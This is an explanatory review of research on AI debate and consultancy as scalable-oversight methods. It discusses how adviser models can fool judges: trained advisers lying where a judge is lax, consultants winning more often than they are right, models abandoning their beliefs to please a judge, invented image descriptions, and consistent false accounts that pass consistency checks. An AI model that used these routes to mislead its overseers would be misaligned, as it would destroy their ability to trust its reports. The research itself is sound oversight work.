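Kenton and colleagues also looked for the trend Khan and colleagues reported, in which more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, and found a weaker version of it. On text extraction, the judge was somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, but on closed tasks neither the ratings nor the accuracy varied much. All the debaters were more persuasive when defending the true answer. In the conference version of the paper, they add that this advantage grew with a debater's rating, but only on text extraction.

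They held no new conversations for the open procedures. They asked the adviser model each question directly, then selected the existing consultancies in which it defended that answer. They relabelled the debates in the same way, treating the debater whose side matched the model's direct answer as the one that had chosen its side. This shows what happens when an adviser defends its own opinion, but leaves out the training that Roger's argument depends on.

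The critics were largely right about accuracy. On text extraction, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Roger's questions about an early version of these results led Kenton and colleagues to look for bugs, and they published revised plots on 11 July 2024. The main change was higher accuracy for open consultancy.

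The results differed when the questions were split by whether the adviser had chosen correctly. Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the adviser was right, but much worse when it was wrong. In a consultancy, they were about equally convinced in both cases. Some of this is a selection effect, because the questions an adviser gets wrong tend to be hard, but they were hard in the debates too.

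### Equal accuracy, unequal rewards

In an open consultancy, the adviser's own chance of being right, *c*, replaces the halves in the accuracy formula:

accuracy = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)

As before, *a* is the chance that the judge accepts a true answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a false one.

When *c* is large, the second term hardly matters. For example, two judges might each hear an adviser on 1,000 questions. The trusting judge accepts 95% of answers, whether true or false, while the discerning judge accepts 90% of true answers and 50% of false ones.

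| | *a* | *b* | Correct verdicts if the adviser is right on 900 | If right on 500 | If right on 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 860 | 500 | 320 |
| Discerning judge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 860 | 700 | 620 |

With a good adviser, both judges reach 86% accuracy, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. But the trusting judge contributes nothing, because its verdicts are only as reliable as the adviser.

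The difference matters most in training. Suppose the developer rewards the adviser whenever the judge accepts its answer. With the trusting judge, the average reward is 0.95 whether the answer is true or false, so the adviser has no incentive to prefer the truth. With the discerning judge, the average is 0.90 for a true answer and 0.50 for a false one, so the adviser can gain by correcting its mistakes. The extra reward for a true answer is *a* − *b*, which does not depend on *c*.

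The main reply from debate's supporters to the critics is that a high score for open consultancy may show only that today's advisers are usually right. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where advisers are wrong, or where nobody knows whether they are right, and in those cases Kenton and colleagues' judges did much better with an opponent present.

Roger's argument answers part of this, because training doesn't need a wide gap. If the judge accepts 95% of true answers and 94% of false ones, the truth is still accepted slightly more often, and with enough training the adviser will learn to tell it. But these averages can hide differences between questions. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true answers on every question, 90% of false answers on half the questions, and 98% of false answers on the other half. The average for false answers is still 94%, so honesty looks like the better policy,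 but a fully trained adviser would tell the truth on the first half and lie on the second. The developer, who takes its answers as final, would be wrong on half of all questions.

Debate would have the same problem if a rebuttal never changed which side was more convincing. So the disagreement depends on whether Khan is right that an opponent's criticism can make a false case lose when it would have won unopposed. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results support Khan, though they used models that had not been trained to win.

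Judges aren't always to blame for trusting too much, either. A judge trained alongside an open consultant will learn that the consultant is nearly always right, start accepting everything, and stop giving useful rewards. Roger anticipated this and advised judges to rate each justification as if a coin flip had chosen the consultant's side. To teach judges to do this, Roger recommended practice with assigned consultancy, in which advisers argue randomly assigned sides of questions with known answers.

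### Measuring the incentive directly

Sudhir and colleagues accept the critics' objection to assigned consultancy, but they don't want to replace it with open consultancy. They describe OpenTrust, a procedure in which the adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would be more accurate than most procedures with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. Any accuracy figure for a consultancy depends on an assumption about how often advisers lie, and Sudhir and colleagues see no good one. Assuming that advisers lie half the time makes the baseline weak, and stronger models may not lie at the same rate as current ones.

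They propose measuring the reward for honesty itself. Their agent score difference, or ASD, compares two separate conversations about the same question:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it assigns to the false answer after an adviser argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both advisers completely. If we treat the acceptance rates of the two invented judges as probabilities, the trusting judge scores zero and the discerning one about 0.59.

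A logarithm becomes infinite when a judge assigns an answer zero probability, so they used squared errors in their experiment instead. In the form they give, the squares cancel and the score is 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), which is twice the gap *a* − *b* with probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. A perfect judge scores 2, and a judge that cannot tell truth from lies scores 0.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models as advisers, some of which had a calculator. They call the setup "propaganda" when the judge reads a single argument and asks no questions.

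| Procedure | Score | Half the score: *p*(true) − *p*(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Consultancy came last by a wide margin on a measure designed to be fair to it. Advisers gained less from honesty when the judge questioned them than when the judge ignored them and decided alone. Reading one argument did little harm, so Sudhir and colleagues blame the questioning, which they think gave consultants a chance to persuade the judge.

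Some of the gap could also come from the prompts, which gave the consultants clearer permission to deceive. The consultants' instructions were that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The advisers in the other procedures were asked to argue as well as they could for an assigned answer and to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make it right. The experiment is small, with one weak judge and problems that the judge could often solve alone, and debate's lead over direct answering is modest. Even so, the experiment makes it harder to argue that consultancy looks bad only because of how people have scored it.

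### People with a mostly reliable adviser

The judges in these experiments were models. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues studied people in the situation the critics have in mind. They recruited 192 people online and gave them difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half the participants went straight into a free conversation with the model, while the other half first read its arguments for both answers.

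Reading both cases made people more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The formula helps to explain how both can be true. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so any improvement in catching its errors counts for a quarter as much in the total, and a small loss of trust on the other three quarters can cancel it. To beat an adviser that is right with probability *c*, a judge has to satisfy

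(1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) > *c*(1 − *a*)

or in other words catch more false answers than it wrongly rejects true ones. With a 75% adviser, a judge who rejects 10% of the true answers must catch more than 30% of the false ones just to do better than believing everything. With a 90% adviser, it must catch more than 90%. Neither of the invented judges, at 86%, did as well as they would have by accepting all 900 true answers along with the 100 false ones.

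Giving people other sources didn't solve the problem. In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online, some with a research plan the model had written. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many successful participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This is a sensible way to use an adviser, but it becomes less useful as models come to know everything their users know.

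Open consultancy therefore remains hard to beat on accuracy, for people as well as models, and researchers have begun to take it more seriously in later studies. Elasky and colleagues included an open consultancy in their 2026 comparison, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested debate against stronger forms of consultancy than the original.

### Whether advisers defend what they believe

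The critics' case assumes that a real adviser would usually argue for its own opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which had no agreed right answer. They put about 300 questions to four models, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. They treated these stable answers as the models' beliefs.

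They then let each model choose a side and told it to persuade a judge, whose character they had invented to clash with the model's belief. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their beliefs more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

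So an adviser that is free to choose what to argue doesn't necessarily argue for what it believes. The goal of persuading the judge, with a hint about how to do it, was enough to make these models argue against their beliefs. Roger would expect this, since training an adviser to be convincing is supposed to override its preferences. Whether the adviser then argues for the truth depends on what the judge finds convincing, and these judges seemed to have strong prior sympathies.

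Models won less often when they argued against their beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. Assigned consultancy does force models to argue badly for things they don't believe, as the critics say, but this makes the judge's task easier when the assigned answer is false. In an assigned consultancy, the model defending a false answer usually knows it is false. In real use, the model would more often be sincerely mistaken and, if Carro and colleagues are right, more persuasive as a result. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against open consultants who were wrong than against assigned ones who were wrong. They attributed this to harder questions, but conviction may also have played a part. Assigning right and wrong answers equally often therefore exaggerates how often an adviser is wrong, while the assignment itself may understate how convincing a wrong adviser is.

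There are reasons to be careful with the 2025 result. When the researchers had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it judged that those written against the model's belief were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may require more elaborate arguments, as it can for people, but they don't know whether this applies to models. The higher-rated arguments may have lost because of the judge's own opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of its repeated verdicts, regardless of who was arguing or how well. If its opinions resembled those of the other models, they would have tended to win when defending their beliefs because the judge already agreed.

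### Making a lone adviser's claims checkable

Critics and defenders of consultancy are therefore arguing about *b*, the chance that a judge accepts a false answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a way to limit *b* without an opponent. A person may ask the model anything about its claim, but gives weight only to the results of checks, not to the model's explanations themselves. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

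The person first decides how much evidence is enough. Each passed check adds to the total, and the person accepts the claim when the total reaches that threshold. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

Their example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains any conflicts. The schedule has to satisfy *J* requirements about speakers and rooms, each of which the organiser can check against fixed records. If the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*. The model can't lower that probability, because it can't predict which requirement will be checked.

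A chance of 1/*J* may be tiny. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need 598 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so checking the whole list once would take less work. Random checks save work when a false claim must fail in many places. If every bad schedule broke at least 20 of the 200 requirements, each check would have at least a one in ten chance of catching it, and 29 checks would cut the chance of wrongly accepting it to below 5%.

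The organiser could make a mistake on any of those 29 checks. If the organiser misreads one check in a hundred, a perfect schedule passes all 29 only about 75% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and Zhang and colleagues work out which lengths of review keep both errors within set limits. For tired or inexpert reviewers, there may be no such length. In other cases, several small checks succeed where a single large one fails. To test whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. Under the paper's assumptions about mental effort, a person can do these five tests reliably with less effort than the full multiplication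 would need.

Where such checks exist, they answer the debate side's main objection. Suppose the review accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true claim from an honest model at least 95% of the time. Then *b* is at most 0.05 and *a* is at least 0.95, so the reward for honesty is at least 0.90 higher than the reward for lying. If the judge treats every rejected claim as false, accuracy is at least 95% whatever *c* is, so the judge doesn't need to estimate how often the adviser tells the truth.

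A schedule or a multiplication comes with checks, but they are hard to find for a question such as why a character in a story lied to her brother. The guarantees apply only once somebody has shown how often a check would catch a false answer, and the simulations in the paper had no such guarantee. In them, one model defended answers to difficult science and exam questions while another questioned it, and no people took part. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the second rejected most of them.

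## The case that ability decides: what consultants and debaters must be able to do

The choice between debate and consultancy may matter less than which models take part. A debate opponent that has misread a photograph can't correct a mistake about it, and a consultant that loses track of the judge's questions can't give the judge useful answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found no significant advantage for debate when GPT-4, then a poor debater, replaced skilled people.

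Adhikari and Lapata put this view most clearly. They write that their method relies on models that can follow the rules of a debate or a consultancy, describe an image in detail, and defend an answer with coherent and relevant arguments. They call these abilities necessary but not sufficient. Their advisers were small models of unequal skill, so their results show how each procedure performs when an adviser is weak.

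### Four small models and a blind judge

The advisers were four open vision-language models, which take images and text as input: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Each had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters. The questions came from three test collections. MME has yes/no questions about what an image shows, MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects, and MathVista has mathematical questions about charts and diagrams. When they answered alone, the advisers differed most on MathVista, where Qwen2.5-VL got 70.3% of the questions right and Molmo-O got 40.0%.

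Adhikari and Lapata had each pair of models debate only the questions on which the two models disagreed. The debates lasted two rounds, which was as much text as the models could handle. In the consultancies, each model defended its own answer to the same questions for two rounds while the judge asked probing questions.

The judge scored each claim from 1 to 3 for relevance to the question, acceptability (whether it made sense and fitted the adviser's other claims), and credibility (mostly how detailed it was). It kept only claims that scored 3 on all three criteria and compared them with the adviser's own description of the image, as in the helmet example.

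In one published verdict, the judge had to decide whether an image showed fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan but concluded that there were fewer cars. Its description of the image had mentioned only clouds and sky, so the judge discounted what it said about vehicles. The other debater first listed a tandem bicycle among the grey cars, then said it was not a car. But its description did include the bicycle, and the judge sided with this debater. When debaters are this unreliable, the judge spends much of its effort working out what each one has seen.

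The next table gives the percentage of disputed questions that each model got right alone, and that the judge got right after hearing it.

| Adviser | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Debate beat consultancy for every model, but its lead shrank from 12.8 points with the weakest adviser to 0.6 with the strongest. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy rose with the consultant's own, as expected if ability decides the outcome. In debate, the judge's accuracy hardly varied between models, partly because each debate counts towards the results of both participants.

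### Two models know more than one

Much of debate's lead may have come from the second model's knowledge rather than the argument. When two models disagree about a yes/no question, one must be right, so in a debate one side always defends the correct answer. In a consultancy, this happens only when the consultant is right. Molmo-O was wrong on about 69% of its disputed questions, but in a debate the judge also heard from a model that was better at the task. In many of the experiments described earlier, both debaters were copies of the same model, so the second debater added no new knowledge.

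Double consultancy, in which neither model replies to the other, would separate the two effects. Adhikari and Lapata didn't run it, but their figures allow a different rough check. A judge that always believed Qwen2.5-VL when it disagreed with another model would have been right 55.0% of the time. With two rounds of debate, the judge was right 60.5% of the time, a modest gain that required a lot of extra computation.

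They also didn't report how often the blind judge would have been right with no adviser. A judge may do better than chance without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video tests, including a version of MMMU, but withheld the pictures. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, because a question's wording often reveals the answer. The judge in the debates probably had less to gain from such clues, because it was a much smaller model and faced only disputed questions, which tend to be harder. Still, some of its correct verdicts may have owed little to either adviser. Nearly half of the debates (4,058 of 8,659) were about MME's yes/no questions, where random guessing is right half the time.

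### Winning more often than being right

Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each adviser won with how often it was right. Every consultant except Qwen2.5-VL won more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata call such advisers "deceptive", although these models were defending answers they had chosen themselves and had not been told to mislead anyone. In debate, win rates stayed close to accuracy and mostly rose with it, though LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the tests where it was more accurate.

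Part of this contrast follows from the rules. Suppose two models disagree about 100 yes/no questions, and one is right on 60 and the other on 40. In debate, only one of them can win each question, so if one wins more often than it is right, the other must win less often than it is right. Consultants answering the same questions don't have this limit, and a trusting judge could let each of them win 80. Debate therefore keeps the average win rate in line with average accuracy even when the judge picks at random. The better evidence for debate is that the more accurate advisers tended to win more, which random verdicts would not produce.

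The trusting judge matters more once a developer trains models on its verdicts. Adhikari and Lapata had a model rewrite each verdict as an explanation of the answer, worded as if the writer could see the image. They used these explanations to train LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had taken no part in the debates, and LLaVA-OneVision, one of the advisers. For each test, they left out the explanations drawn from that test's questions.

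| Model and training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before training | 33.5 | 69.1 | 33.7 | 45.3 |
| … on consultancy explanations | 33.3 | 59.3 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| … on debate explanations | 36.6 | 75.4 | 44.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, before training | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| … on consultancy explanations | 47.7 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| … on debate explanations | 51.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 67.5 |

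Consultancy explanations made the weaker model worse on average and the stronger one slightly better, while debate explanations helped both. The consultancy data was flawed because each disputed question led to two consultancies for different answers, and whenever the judge accepted both, the question entered the training data twice with conflicting answers. Debate avoids this problem because it yields one verdict per question.

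Even the debate verdicts were wrong about 40% of the time, yet training on them raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 6.8 points. Some of that gain may have come from practice in writing out reasoning before answering, which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly. For the MMMU test, the researchers trained only on MathVista explanations, because models also trained on MME's many yes/no questions tended to lose the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. These results support using debate to produce training data for small models, but they don't show how much of the gain came from correct verdicts.

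### What each role demands

Adhikari and Lapata's list of abilities covers both procedures. Separating the roles shows where their demands differ.

| Ability | Consultant | Debater |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | Stay in role and answer what the judge asks | Stay in role and write only its own speeches |
| Perception | See the evidence correctly, since nobody else will report it | See it correctly, though an opponent may catch a mistake |
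| Faithful description | Report details that count against its answer | Report its own evidence accurately and leave the rest to the opponent |
| Reasoning | Reach the answer in steps the judge can follow | Do this while another model attacks the steps |
| Consistency | Keep to one account through all the judge's questions | Keep to one account after reading a rival one |
| Answering questions | Essential, because the judge has no other way to probe | Needed only if the rules let the judge speak |
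| Rebuttal | Not needed | Find the flaw in the other case and make the judge see it |
| Long context | Keep track of its exchange with the judge | Keep track of both sides' speeches |

Debate mainly adds rebuttal, so its benefit depends on how well the opponent rebuts. Suppose a judge would accept a certain false case 70% of the time if nobody answered it, and the opponent convincingly refutes it in a fraction *r* of debates. The judge then accepts the false case with probability 0.7 × (1 − *r*). That is 14% if *r* is 0.8, but 63% if *r* is 0.1, which is little better than a consultancy. The judge may do worse than this in practice, because a skilled liar may also persuade the judge that the true case is flawed.

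For this reason, debate works best between advisers of similar skill. Adhikari and Lapata noticed poorer results in both consultancy and debate when the two models differed widely in skill, as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL did on MME. A weaker debater may lose even when it has the right answer. Two copies of one model are evenly matched by design but likely to share blind spots.

In consultancy, the consultant or the judge has to do the work that an opponent would do in a debate, so consultancy may not be easier to run with limited models, even though a consultant doesn't need to rebut anyone. Either the consultant volunteers the evidence against its own answer, which takes honesty more than skill, or the judge has to think of the question that brings it out. A weak but honest consultant can therefore be more useful than a brilliant dishonest one, whereas a dishonest debater does less harm if its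 opponent is good enough.

### How faithfully models describe images

By 2026, leading models can easily follow the rules of a two-round debate, but faithful description is still difficult. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, sort errors of description into four main kinds: inventing something that isn't in the image, describing something wrongly, misreading text, and miscounting. An adviser that calls a knitted cap a helmet describes it wrongly, and if it then reports four helmets, it also miscounts. They don't count hedges such as "it looks like" as errors, which is sensible for advisers too, since a judge needs to know when an adviser is unsure.

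How often these errors occur depends heavily on the image. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct 1,000 long descriptions written by Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model released in late 2025. The researchers chose images likely to cause mistakes, so the error rates are higher than for an average image.

| Images (200 of each) | Descriptions with an error | Errors per description | Typical error |
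|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 26% | 0.3 | Colour, or what an object is |
| Charts | 41% | 1.0 | Misread text |
| Screenshots | 68% | 1.4 | Misread text |
| Film frames | 88% | 3.1 | Where things are |
| Posters | 90% | 2.9 | Where things are |

The descriptions averaged about 200 words, so even three errors leave most of the text correct. An error matters in a debate only if the answer to the question depends on it and an opponent notices it. When Wang and colleagues showed models the image and the uncorrected description and asked them to mark the wrong words, none scored above 0.13 on a scale where 1 means finding every wrong word and marking no others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on these real mistakes but 0.66 on mistakes planted by another model. Marking exact words is harder than winning an argument about one disputed object, but these scores suggest that *r* may be low for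 unintentional errors of perception, which other models are prone to make too.

Greater general ability has improved faithfulness less than one might expect. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 2,170 questions about images. They found unsupported content in 25.8% of GPT-5.1's answers, 27.7% of GPT-5.2's and 32.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of Adhikari and Lapata's small advisers. Longer answers tend to do worse on this measure, and claim-by-claim scoring suggested that Gemini was not much more prone to invention than GPT. But the newer GPT model did slightly worse than the older one, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that longer chains of reasoning give a model more chances to say something the image doesn't support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) shows a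 similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on questions that models answer from memory, up from its predecessor's 63.2%, but its factual accuracy on questions about images was no better, at 46.1% compared with 46.9%.

Specialised images are harder still for models. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that on chest X-rays, automatic keyword matching flagged a hallucination in about 71% of outputs from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

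An error count also misses omissions, and an entirely true description can be useless to a blind judge if it leaves out the one detail that matters. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a set-up close to a blind judge's. One model described an image, and a text-only model then answered about 50 multiple-choice questions on it from the description alone. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it looked at the images itself, but accuracy fell by about 9 points when the text-only model relied on GPT-5's descriptions. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another of Adhikari and Lapata's advisers, accuracy fell by 32.4 points. The two models were only about 9 points apart when they answered from the images, so most of the gap in accuracy from their descriptions came from how well they put what they saw into words.

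The models that wrote the descriptions didn't know what the questions would be. An adviser in a debate or a consultancy knows the question and can concentrate on the relevant part of the image, so it should lose less of the information that matters. However, the descriptions generally became less useful when Yang and colleagues gave the models a long list of aspects to cover. GPT-5's score fell from 90.3% to 83.2%, and in the example they show, it filled in the list like a form. Debate prompts tend to be long and prescriptive, so a model that follows all the rules may describe the image less well as a result.

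A blind judge can't even be sure that its adviser has looked at an image before describing it. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and nothing in the wording set these descriptions apart from real ones. Such a description can pass the judge's usual tests of detail and internal consistency.

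Most of these measurements concern models from 2025 and early 2026, and vision has since improved. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier. Models had traditionally been weak at simple tasks such as reading a clock face or counting objects. In the same tests, the two models' geometric reasoning was still comparable to a young child's.

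### Looking before reading

A debater must also stick to what it saw after reading a confident statement that contradicts it. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied a failure they call contextual sycophancy, in which accompanying text overrides what a model can see in an image. They paired each of 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. A similar pair would be a photograph of a three-legged cat and a caption that mentions its four legs.

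They varied when GPT-5.1 got to read the false sentence.

| Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 sees only the image | 26.3% |
| It sees the image and the false sentence together | 7.9% |
| It describes the image without the sentence, and the description counts as the answer | 49.7% |
| It describes the image after reading the sentence, and a second step decides | 63.7% |
| It describes the image without the sentence, and a second step weighs both | 84.2% |

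The last two procedures differ only in whether the model read the sentence before describing the image, which made a difference of 20.5 points. Withholding the text helped four of the five other models by between 3 and 9 points and lowered Kimi-K2.5's score. The wording of the false text also mattered. On a smaller set of pictures with false sentences written by GPT-4o instead of Gemini, GPT-5.1 got 68.0% right even when it saw the image and sentence together.

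Lai and Huang did not study debates, but an opponent's speech is also text that may contradict the image. One debate that Adhikari and Lapata published looks like a case of this. Two Molmo models argued about a map on which darker states had more hospital beds per person. In the first round, one said that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other said the opposite. After reading each other's speeches, they swapped positions in the second round. A judge could not have learned from this exchange which state was darker. One debate can't establish why they swapped, and the instructions may have contributed, since the second-round prompt ended with a leftover line telling the debaters to write for the first round.

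If reading a rival account can change what a model reports, it is safer to have each adviser describe the evidence before it reads anything from the other side. Adhikari and Lapata's separate descriptions do this, as do the simultaneous opening statements in the story experiments. A consultant has no opponent, but a false assumption in the judge's question can still mislead it. On items that Zhou and colleagues designed to test whether models go along with misleading instructions, GPT-5.1 hallucinated 17% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 30.5%.

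### How well models argue

Arguing was a weak point of the models that played advisers in 2023, but by mid-2026 AI models were better at it than people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, a listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but the AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

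The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to a professional fundraiser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far listeners' views moved than the number of accurate claims.

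This is another reason for the word limits in debate and consultancy experiments. It also raises a doubt about judges that reward detail, as Adhikari and Lapata's judge did when scoring credibility. An adviser that makes many specific claims about an image will score well on detail whether or not the claims are true.

Political persuasion is an imperfect guide to persuading a judge, because the questions had no right answers, the listeners weren't looking for deception, and persuading someone isn't the same as reasoning well. Each listener also heard only one side, as in a consultancy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to whether its claims were accurate (a correlation of 0.05). A consultancy's judge, however, knows that the adviser may be wrong and can refuse to believe claims it can't check.

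## Why these abilities are not enough

An adviser can have all of these abilities and still lead the judge to the wrong answer. Adhikari and Lapata call the abilities necessary but not sufficient, because a model that follows the rules can still deceive, and an eloquent one can describe things that aren't there. Advisers can also fail in other ways, and not all of the abilities are in fact necessary.

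### What a debate can do without

Advisers need to describe things faithfully when the judge depends on words, as a blind judge does. In the 2018 digit experiment, the advisers showed the judge pixels instead of describing the image. Similarly, an adviser that could not describe ribbed wool could show the judge a patch of the photograph, but it would still have to recognise the cap and know which patch mattered.

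Some debates need little argument either. In one formal protocol from 2025, one of the two advisers only estimates how likely the other's claims are to be true. Only two requirements therefore apply in every case. The advisers must follow the rules, and at least one of them must know something relevant to the answer and have a way to convey it to the judge.

### Lies and inventions that fit together

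The adviser defending the answer of four helmets may know that the grey object is a woollen cap and still follow the rules, argue coherently and use its accurate vision to choose the lie that will be hardest to catch. Nobody contradicts the adviser in a consultancy, and although an opponent can do so in a debate, a careful liar will deny that the cap has ribs.

An adviser can give the same false account without lying. Perhaps it mistook the cap for a helmet and added the hard shell, strap and shiny crown that helmets usually have. Adhikari and Lapata's blind judge can check such an account only for consistency, so the account passes as long as the adviser sticks to it. The judge's instructions also allow claims that go beyond the description without contradicting it, so the adviser can invent more details. The same test can penalise honesty, because an adviser that first reports four helmets,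 then looks again and corrects itself to three, has contradicted its own description.

If two advisers each give a consistent account and the judge can't tell which is true, the judge will pick the true one about half the time. In the earlier notation, *a* and *b* are then both 0.5. Adding an opponent is an improvement, because the judge is now guessing instead of being confidently wrong, but the reward for honesty, *a* − *b*, is still zero.

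To do better, the judge needs evidence that the advisers can't make up.

| What the judge receives | What it can be sure of | What an adviser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A description | That the adviser wrote it | Invent anything |
| A description and later claims that match it | That the adviser has kept to its account | Invent the account at the start |
| A quotation that software has matched to the source | That these words are in the source | Choose words that mislead out of context |
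| A patch that software has copied from the image | What this part of the image looks like | Choose a patch that misleads |
| The whole image | Whatever the judge can make out for itself | Talk the judge out of what it sees |

Verified quotations served this purpose in the story experiments. For images, Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving future judges partial access to the image. In the helmet case, an adviser could name a region and software could show the judge that part of the photograph. This would also help in a consultancy if the judge could choose the region, but the judge would have to inspect all four supposed helmets. In a debate, the opponent would direct the judge to the grey one.

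### Judges who can see the image

A judge that can see the evidence can still be misled by a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked each model whether the answer was definitely right, probably right, probably wrong or definitely wrong. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures likely to cause mistakes. In the main set of 180 questions, 96 of the proposed answers were wrong. For each image, question and answer, the researchers varied only the accompanying text. The judge saw either no explanation, a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had led to the answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

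| Text with the answer | Judges rejected wrong answers | Judges rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With a plain justification, their acceptance of right answers (*a*) rose from 76.7% to 87.4%, and their acceptance of wrong ones (*b*) rose from 57.6% to 70.3%. The gap between the two narrowed only slightly, from 19.1 points to 17.1. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the change.

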